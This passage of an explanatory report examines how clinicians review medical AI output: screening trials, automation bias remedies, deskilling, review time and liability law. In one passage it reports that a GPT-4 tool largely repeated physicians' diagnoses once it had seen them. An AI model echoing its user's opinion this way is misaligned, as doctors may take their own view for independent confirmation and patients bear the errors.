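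Under the rule for very high scores, readers can't dismiss a case by themselves, even if they see nothing wrong. Arbitrators have to look at it, though they can still reject the flag, as Warren's did. O'Hare reports in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who helps lead the EDITH trial, said Warren's findings would help decide how the trial should handle cases that a person considers negative but the AI flags as positive.

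To count as better than standard screening, an AI group must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and recall no more than two extra women per 1,000. An accurate AI could fail the first test if arbitrators reject too many of its correct flags. The researchers will record arbitration rates and how readers behave with different products, thresholds and session lengths. This should help them distinguish an inaccurate AI from one that people ignored.

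The first main results will cover cancers found and women recalled, but not interval cancers, which require more than three years of follow-up. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so the final results are unlikely before late 2031. The NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present system, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), the news agency Xinhua's report on the launch.

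### Do women accept losing a reader?

Women screened at an EDITH centre take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that they can ask for two human readers without AI by contacting the centre or telling staff at the appointment. Women who don't ask won't know which group they are in. If a woman objects after her appointment, the AI may already have helped to read her mammogram, and the centre can't undo that.

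The sheet says that AI may lead to more recalls and that some women may find these distressing. It also says that tests have found the AI as accurate as a human expert. In the group where the AI sorts images first, it says that one expert will check the images if the AI rates the risk as low. The sheet is less explicit about the group where the AI reads second. It tells these women that the AI will look for cancers the expert might have missed. The only indication that one fewer expert may read their images is a general statement that "at least one" expert will read images with AI.

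The London study by Kelly and colleagues also used an opt-out system, and 43 women declined, compared with 10,878 cases in the data. That rate of about 0.4% isn't a good measure of how women feel about replacing a reader with AI, because the AI had no effect on their care, both human readers stayed, and women who never noticed the information couldn't object.

EDITH should provide better evidence, because its researchers will interview some of the women about AI in screening and ask those who opt out why they did so. They also plan to study how screening staff feel about using AI.

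## What makes a clinician's review more reliable?

A remedy that makes clinicians less likely to accept the AI's errors can also make them more likely to reject its good advice. Trials therefore need to count the two kinds of mistake separately, but several of the best report only an overall score that combines them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they consider, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If clinicians must record an opinion before seeing the software's answer, the first answer they consider is their own.

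Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's answers. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other gave provisional answers first and could then revise them. The radiologists who answered first rarely revised their answers, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the group that saw its answers from the start did slightly better, even though it accepted more of the AI's errors. Answering first took no more time.

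In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as the physicians, so they usually benefited from being swayed by it. Having physicians answer first might work better in a trial where the AI made more errors.

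The order of answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first and 48% of the time when it had already received the physician's answers. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation may partly be seeing her own opinion repeated. Developers could prevent this by having the software store its answer before it receives the doctor's.

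Deciding first doesn't guarantee that clinicians will keep a correct answer. In the Milan mammography study, radiologists without heatmaps followed wrong advice about a third of the time, whether or not they made their own decision before seeing it. But deciding first does leave a record of what the clinician thought without the AI. Everett and colleagues could therefore count 52 cases in which physicians' diagnosis and next steps improved after they saw the AI's answer and 12 in which they got worse.

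### Showing the AI's output only when it matters

Software could show its output only when it is confident or when it disagrees with the clinician. Clinicians would have less to check, and an alert after a disagreement would show them which case to look at again. The "safety net" in Germany's PRAIM study worked this way, and about one in 11 of its alerts concerned a woman with cancer. That is a good yield for screening, but the study didn't compare the safety net with showing radiologists all of the software's output.

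Clinicians soon learn what the absence of an alert means, so hiding the output doesn't remove its influence. In PRAIM, the worklist of waiting cases showed the "normal" tags before radiologists opened a case, and some chose their viewer based on them. Eisemann and colleagues attribute this partly to the two viewers not displaying each other's annotations properly at consensus meetings. A hospital that wants an independent first reading has to hide the AI's result in the worklist as well as on the image.

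Showing doctors only confident output could also withhold help where they most want it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that recommends fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Across the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in some types of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Hiding the advice in those cases would protect doctors from much of the weak advice but leave them with help mainly where guidelines already exist.

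### Showing uncertainty: the 2026 nudge trial

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers labelled 80% certain are correct. Language models tend to write right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, so a doctor needs some other signal of which ones to doubt.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a signal. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the other group also saw a nudge with two parts:

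- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes;
- an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a traffic light, based on the average of ratings from three language models.

Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial and set the rules for the traffic light in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would be the raters. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

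Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, so a gain of this size could matter, though the true effect may be very small.

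The overall score doesn't show whether the nudge also made physicians doubt correct advice. If the score is an average over all six cases, the same result could come from a gain of 15.2 points on the three cases with flawed advice and no change on the other three, or from a gain of 20.2 points on the first three and a loss of 5 on the others. Separate scores for the two kinds of case would settle this. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so either could account for most of the effect.

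A larger doubt is whether the traffic light would detect a model's own mistakes. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher inserted. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a rater that is the same model may well approve it, and the other two raters may have learned the same wrong fact from similar training data. The nudge costs little per case, but a hospital would need to test it on errors that models make themselves before relying on it.

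### Making clinicians think first

Some designs slow the clinician down by showing the software's answer only on request or after a delay. In earlier experiments reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues, such "cognitive forcing" reduced reliance on AI and improved performance but took more time. Most experiments on how people work with AI have used lay people, who may respond to a delay differently from a doctor with a full waiting room.

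Sivaraman and colleagues tested less direct advice as another way to make doctors reason for themselves. They asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments for up to six complex sepsis cases. Each physician saw a single type of AI advice on all but one of their cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
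|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Direct recommendations led to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid, although designers of less directive advice would hope for the opposite. No format led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no AI.

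The physicians who saw one recommendation seem to have used it as a starting point. They chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about the same for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a slightly different dose of fluid or drug, and these plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation. One physician said the AI prompted more thought because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". A physician who saw several options found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

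Spitzer's radiologists were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list than one given alone. Both experiments suggest that a single clear answer can be easier to criticise than several. But a treatment plan can be adjusted slightly, unlike a decision about whether a woman needs a biopsy.

### Training and planted errors

Training could teach clinicians where a particular tool fails, such as in dense breasts or on images from an unfamiliar scanner. General lessons about AI protect less. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of them and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Knowing a tool's overall accuracy may not help much either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, all four second readers knew the AI's accuracy figures, yet they found fewer cancers when reviewing its readings than when reviewing a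 colleague's.

Practice with immediate feedback looks more promising. In Groh's study, doctors learned the correct answer after every image and seldom gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion, but the study had no comparison group without feedback.

Hospitals could give clinicians feedback at work by planting AI errors among the cases they review. Airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. Similarly, a hospital could occasionally add an old mammogram on which the AI had missed a cancer. Clinicians would then see errors more often, and people are better at finding things they expect to find. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well doctors review AI, but it seems nobody has tested in hospitals whether planting them regularly keeps doctors alert over months.

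Assessing an individual clinician would take many planted errors. A radiologist who caught 10 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If one case in 100 were a test, the tests would take only 1% of her time, but she would have to read 2,000 mammograms to see 20 of them, which is 40 hours of work at 50 an hour. The hospital would also have to ensure that no planted error entered a real patient's record, so stored images are much safer to use than live prescriptions or notes.

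### Counting overrides and their results

A clinician's override rate means little unless we also know how many of the overrides were correct. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. One radiologist overrides 40 and is right about 30, which leaves 20 of the AI's errors and adds 10 of her own, for a total of 30. Another overrides 120 and is right about 35. He catches more of the AI's errors but adds 85 of his own, for a total of 100, so his patients would have been better off if he had accepted every answer.

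*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a design in which each reader reviews at least 18 chest X-rays at each of ten sessions over three months, while researchers track how often the reader agrees with the AI. Rising agreement would be a useful warning, but it could mean either that the reader has stopped checking the AI's output or that she has learned when the AI is right. The hospital needs the correct diagnoses to tell which.

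The correct diagnosis may be clear within days for a fracture, but it can take years for a missed breast cancer, and one radiologist will have few such cases. Hospitals can collect enough cases sooner by pooling results across a department, but this hides the differences between individuals, which Yu and colleagues found to be large. If managers used these results to discipline people, clinicians would have a reason to agree with the AI whenever they were unsure.

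### Choosing which cases need a clinician

Another approach is to divide cases between the model and the clinician according to which is more likely to be right. Everett and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which researchers trained a model to perform best on the tissue images where pathologists were weakest, and to identify when a pathologist's opinion was needed.

CoDoC, a system Google DeepMind published in 2023, learns from past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI and refers new cases in that range to clinicians. On stored mammograms from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

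Screening programmes have since moved towards sorting mammograms by the AI's score alone, as in the MASAI trial, a simpler rule that doesn't depend on predicting where the human readers will fail. A learned rule for dividing cases between the AI and clinicians may be more accurate, but it can go out of date when the readers, scanners or software change. If it leaves some cases entirely to the AI, no clinician checks them, so its safety depends on whether the developers were right about which cases don't need a check.

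### Does the ability to check last?

A clinician who can catch the AI's mistakes may lose that ability after years of working with it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video, but the doctor still has to notice any it misses.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage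 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. After AI arrived, the centres randomly assigned its use by examination date, but Zhou points out that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were part of this assignment. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference can't explain the fall.

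In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A bad habit is as harmful as a lost skill to a patient examined without AI, but it should be easier to correct.

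Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
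|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest the loss may be temporary.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a situation closer to the Polish one. A Japanese centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Adenoma detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI. But the study covered only one centre, and doctors' improvement with practice could have hidden some loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

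If the Polish effect is real, it would also distort trials of the AI. Doctors who use AI on some patients may examine the others less carefully, which would make the AI appear more beneficial than it is.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Regular sessions without AI would give doctors practice and let hospitals measure their unaided skill, but they would put patients at risk. A meta-analysis cited by Zhou found adenomas in 44.7% of patients examined with AI and 36.7% of those examined without it, so each 100 patients examined without AI could include eight whose adenomas go unfound. Using stored videos instead would avoid that risk, but finding a growth on a recording doesn't test how well a doctor handles the camera.

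### How long does a proper check take?

In the GEMINI study, a routine mammogram reading took 59 seconds. Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms from 100 women, recording her own opinion of each before looking at the AI's result. She spends 10 seconds on the result for each of the 90 women the AI doesn't flag and two minutes on each of the 10 it does. These checking times are guesses, but they give a sense of scale:

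Two readers without AI: 200 × 59 seconds ≈ 197 minutes

One reader without AI: 100 × 59 seconds ≈ 98 minutes

Checking the AI: (90 × 10 seconds) + (10 × 2 minutes) = 35 minutes

Replacing one of two readers with AI should save 98 minutes, but checking the AI takes 35. The net saving of 63 minutes is about 32% of the original reading time, close to the 36% reduction in Stockholm after a hospital replaced one reader with AI. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to replace, and the same check would add 35 minutes to the list.

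Other uses of AI free up less time for review. Colonoscopy software saves no reading time and adds about 9 to 34 seconds to each inspection, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. It also leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, which takes more time. In simulations, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, so an AI scribe saves time only for clinicians who take longer than that to write a note themselves. Checking a note against the full recording would take as long as the consultation.

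Whether clinicians get this time depends on staffing plans. If a screening unit counts on saving the full 98 minutes and cuts its staff to match, the remaining radiologist has 59 seconds per woman for work that takes 80 seconds. She can keep up only by spending less time on the images or on the AI's result.

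## Who must review the AI's output, and who is liable when review fails?

A radiologist who has too little time to check the AI's result still signs the report, and a patient can sue her if the report is wrong. Device law mainly regulates the companies that make the software. It affects what the radiologist sees on her screen but seldom governs what she does with it. Other laws, which apply to insurers, doctors and therapists, specify when a person must review an AI's output, and negligence law determines who pays when that person misses a mistake. The EU's AI Act overlaps with some of these rules by giving duties to hospitals.

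### What the rules make a clinician do

The US has no general law on clinician review of AI, so the duty depends on the state and the task.

| Rule | In effect since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage | January 2024 | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise reviews a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional decides whether care is medically necessary |
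| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | A licensed provider reads and reviews an AI-written message about a patient's care, or the message says that AI wrote it |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | August 2025 | A licensed professional reviews and approves any treatment plan or recommendation that AI generates |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis reviews all records created with it and tells patients about its use |
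| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | An insurer's medical director individually reviews each denial on medical grounds, using independent judgment |

California's SB 1120 describes the review in the most detail. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on medical grounds, but it may approve care without a clinician. This makes sense for patients because a wrong denial can leave someone untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

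Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. In guidance from February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare allowed these insurers to use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. But before ending coverage, they have to look at the patient's actual condition, not just the prediction.

Illinois bans some uses of AI in therapy even if a therapist would review the output. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation.

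The Texas law leaves the standard of review to the Texas Medical Board's rules on medical records. It doesn't specify whether a doctor must compare an AI-written note with the recording of the consultation or only read it before signing. Under California's AB 3030, a hospital can leave out the notice about AI once a clinician has read the message. Patients could therefore lose the notice even though reviewers in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

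None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires evidence of how often reviewers catch the software's errors. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims that didn't match a list of accepted tests and diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was simple sorting software, not AI.

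At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer therefore has a strong financial reason to keep reviews short, and a rule that only requires a doctor to make the decision does little to prevent that. California's and Arizona's wording would make a 1.2-second denial hard to defend, since nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. But a regulator would need the insurer's computer logs to prove how long the doctor spent.

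Professional bodies put the duty on the individual doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, advised in April 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding to it appropriately and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. A written reason is better evidence of review than a signature, although a doctor who has already seen the AI's answer can easily write a reason to fit it.

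In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The AMA wants doctors to keep the final decision but doesn't want them to carry all the liability for it.

### Four outcomes under negligence law

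To win a negligence case in the US, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. Neither following nor rejecting the AI's output is negligent in itself.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explain that a doctor's liability depends on whether the AI was right, whether the doctor followed it, and whether it recommended standard care.

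| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | No harm, so no liability | Harm. The doctor is probably liable if the AI recommended standard care, and probably not if it recommended something unusual |
| The AI was wrong | Harm. The doctor is probably not liable if the AI recommended standard care, but probably is if it recommended something unusual | No harm, so no liability |

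Suppose the usual dose of a cancer drug is 15 milligrams and the AI recommends 75 for a particular patient. If the doctor gives 15 and the patient dies because they needed the higher dose, the doctor has a good defence, since other competent doctors would have done the same. If the doctor gives 75 and it kills the patient, the AI's recommendation is a weak defence. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to follow AI only when it confirms what they would have done anyway, although AI may be most valuable when it recommends something else.

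This could change as AI becomes more common. If most radiologists come to use a tool that finds small lung cancers, a court may decide that a competent radiologist would have used it and taken its marks seriously. Few courts have ruled on such cases.

The framework also works better for drug doses than for images, because no guideline lists what a radiologist should have noticed on a particular scan. Expert witnesses have to argue about whether a competent colleague would have seen the abnormality, and they already know where it was. If the AI marked that spot before the radiologist signed the report, the mark looks like strong evidence that a competent colleague would have seen it.

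### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with a sham AI, and his colleagues tested how jurors might treat such a mark. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for 682. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had not.

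| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged radiologists who overruled a correct AI flag clearly more harshly than radiologists who had used no AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, they were only slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, and that difference could easily be chance. Overruling the AI therefore increased blame more than agreeing with it reduced blame.

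Telling participants the AI's error rates helped radiologists, especially in the brain bleed case. Participants who knew how many of the AI's flags are false could see that a sensible radiologist has to dismiss many of them. A defence lawyer would want to present that figure, but can only do so if somebody has measured it.

In an earlier experiment on the drug-dose question, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it and giving standard care didn't protect the doctor in the same way. Participants were more sympathetic to doctors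 who followed unusual AI advice than the legal analysis would predict.

These percentages can't predict verdicts, because real juries hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, and many malpractice claims settle before trial. The differences between groups are more useful, because the participants read almost identical stories. The results apply mainly to the US, because in England a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury and asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision.

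### Does fear of being sued make doctors defer?

Both experiments give doctors a reason to follow the AI's recommendations, particularly when it flags a possible disease. The invented screening tool flags 108 of every 1,000 women, 9 of whom have cancer. A radiologist might correctly dismiss 90 of the false flags and wrongly dismiss one true flag. Those 90 women will not sue, so a jury would hear only about the woman whose cancer was missed. The radiologist could protect herself by recalling everyone the AI flags, but then all 99 healthy women would have unnecessary tests.

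In Bernstein's chest X-ray study, unnecessary scans rose slightly when radiologists thought the AI's result would stay on file. Fear of a lawsuit may be part of the reason, but the researchers didn't show that it was, and nobody has measured how much this fear changes what radiologists do in hospitals.

Legal pressure works differently when the AI fails to mark a cancer. A radiologist takes little legal risk by recalling a woman whose images the AI left unmarked. If the radiologist also misses the cancer, the absence of a mark offers little protection in front of a jury. Legal pressure therefore gives radiologists little reason to rely on the absence of a mark, and the readers in Taib's study who missed more of the cancers the AI hadn't marked probably did so for other reasons.

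Whether radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's result may affect their liability as well as their accuracy. In a later experiment, Bernstein's team described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About three quarters of participants blamed the radiologist when they were told the scan had been read only once, with the AI's result available, compared with about half when it had been read first without the AI and then again with it. A hospital that makes radiologists record their own opinion first may also protect them in court, if it has time for the extra reading.

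### The liability sink

Doctors' groups object that the reviewing clinician can be held liable for faults that nobody could reasonably expect her to find. Tom Lawton and colleagues called this a "liability sink" in 2024, a term close to Elish and Hwang's "liability sponge". The AI does much of the work of reaching a decision, and the clinician approves it. If a patient is harmed, the clinician's name is on the decision, and suing her is usually simpler than proving that a company's software was defective.

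A software update might make a mammogram tool miss more cancers in dense breasts. The company could detect this by testing the new version on stored images, and the hospital might notice it in its monthly figures. The radiologist sees one image at a time, so when the tool marks nothing, she can't tell that it has become less reliable. If she misses the cancer too, she could be sued for it.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) reports on research that describes physicians as being in a "no-win" situation, because they are accountable for AI-assisted decisions that they may not fully understand. A rule against discrimination that the US health department finalised in 2024 raised the same worry, because it also covers decision-support tools. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, said that if an algorithm led to discrimination against a patient, "you, solely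 the clinician, are liable now", according to Law360. "Solely" is an overstatement, since the rule also applies to hospitals and insurers that receive federal money, though not to a company merely because it developed the algorithm.

How much a patient can recover from the developer depends on product liability law. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A device maker may also argue that it gave proper warnings to the doctor, who then made the decision. The more clearly a company's manual tells the doctor to check every output, the stronger that argument becomes. Telling the doctor how to check the output can also help a company avoid device regulation under the FDA's criteria for non-device clinical decision support.

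The EU is about to make claims against developers easier. A revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The developer remains fully liable to the patient even if a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm, so it could not reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a clinician should have caught the error.

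British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers standalone software. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the share of respondents who thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps ranged from 77% to 88% across groups. People who already see a problem are more likely to respond to such a call, but the agreement between patients, clinicians and industry is still notable.

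In its final report, the Commission recognised that clinicians could become a liability sink and said they shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal claims, welcomed this. But Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection's deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, called it disappointing that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Townley argued that clearer liability would protect doctors from blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products.

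Medical Protection has an interest in who is held liable, because it helps pay for claims against its members, but its complaint is reasonable. The Commission's statement doesn't set out how a court should divide the cost between a doctor and a developer, and an injured patient still has to decide whom to sue.

### The dispute of October 2026

In the US, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI and received more than 500 (RAPS, *GenAI*). Provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on October 19 (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to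 FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*).

Hospitals had made a similar argument a year earlier. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for standards under which vendors and developers would measure how their devices perform after hospitals start using them. Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for this monitoring. The manufacturers' lobbying group MDMA replied that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. But a locked model's performance can still change when its surroundings do, as Kelly and colleagues found when newer mammogram machines in London made their AI flag too many women.

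The American Medical Association had already asked the White House in 2025 for a policy that apportions liability appropriately and "limits physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". Under its own policy, anyone who orders doctors to use an AI system should also bear the liability if the order prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. Such a rule would most benefit a radiologist whose hospital requires her to use a tool and who can't change its threshold.

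Telehealth companies and providers took a position between the two sides. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy group called for manufacturer accountability but also asked the FDA to compare AI with the care patients would get without it, which in some rural areas is a wait of several months or no care at all. If the risk of lawsuits drove a useful product off the market, patients in those areas would lose the most.

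Developers have several reasons to want clinicians to make the final decision. A clinician can examine the patient, knows things that aren't in the record and, unlike the company, has a licence to practise medicine. The company also can't control how a hospital uses its product. Each health system chooses its own threshold for Epic's sepsis alert, for instance, and decides how many patients each nurse looks after. It would be unfair to hold a developer liable for every alert that an overworked nurse ignored.

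They also have a regulatory reason. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, asks the FDA to rate a device's risk partly by what happens between an output and a clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" and how urgent the decision is. A device with a qualified reviewer would then generally count as less risky than the same device without one, and its maker could expect to need less evidence.

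A reviewer can reduce risk, as the Chamber says, but her qualifications are a poor measure of how many errors she catches. Wrong AI suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study. If developers want the FDA to treat the reviewer as reducing a device's risk, the agency could ask them to show how often reviewers with those qualifications reject the device's mistakes.

Some developers do part of the checking themselves. Accurx, which sells an AI scribe in the UK, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a random sample of notes for accuracy every month, while clinicians still sign off every note. If the company compared the signed notes with recordings, it could also count the errors that clinicians had missed.

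Provider groups, many of which represent hospitals, said less in their comments about hospitals' own responsibilities. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory panel had earlier debated whether accountability for generative AI devices was a matter for the FDA, and argued that it might instead lie with the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy the devices. The technology trade group CTA told the FDA in 2025 that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor generative AI after deployment. A hospital that shows radiologists the AI's result first and gives them 59 seconds per mammogram makes their review less reliable, and neither the developer nor the radiologist can change that.

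### More than one person's job

In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work on health data and software, calls it inadequate to rely "solely on industry or clinician oversight". Clinician review works only if clinicians can understand the system and use it appropriately, and medical training doesn't teach them how algorithms work.

AMIA divides human oversight into four "loops". In the design loop, clinicians and patients help develop the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, changes or overrides its output. In the governance loop, an institution decides which tools to use and what evidence it needs first. In the learning loop, someone monitors performance, manages updates and takes responsibility when the model changes. Most of the state rules cover only the clinical loop, but the faults that an individual clinician is least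 able to notice, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, fall under the learning loop.

The association's minimum conditions for proper oversight include information about the training data, clear limits on use, clinical validation and monitoring after deployment. It also wants labels like those on drugs, with indications and contraindications. A warning such as "do not rely on a negative result in extremely dense breasts" would give a radiologist something specific to act on. It would also make liability easier to assign, since a court could fairly blame a radiologist who ignored the warning, and the fault would be largely the company's if it had left the warning out.

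AMIA wants consistent federal law to replace differing state rules. It also wants a public-private partnership to study how clinicians and AI work together before policymakers settle accountability and liability, but it doesn't propose how to divide the cost of an injury in the meantime. AMIA describes clinician-mediated decision support as generally lower risk than software that acts alone, and the Chamber's request rests on the same assumption.

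## Where may medical AI act without a clinician reviewing each case?

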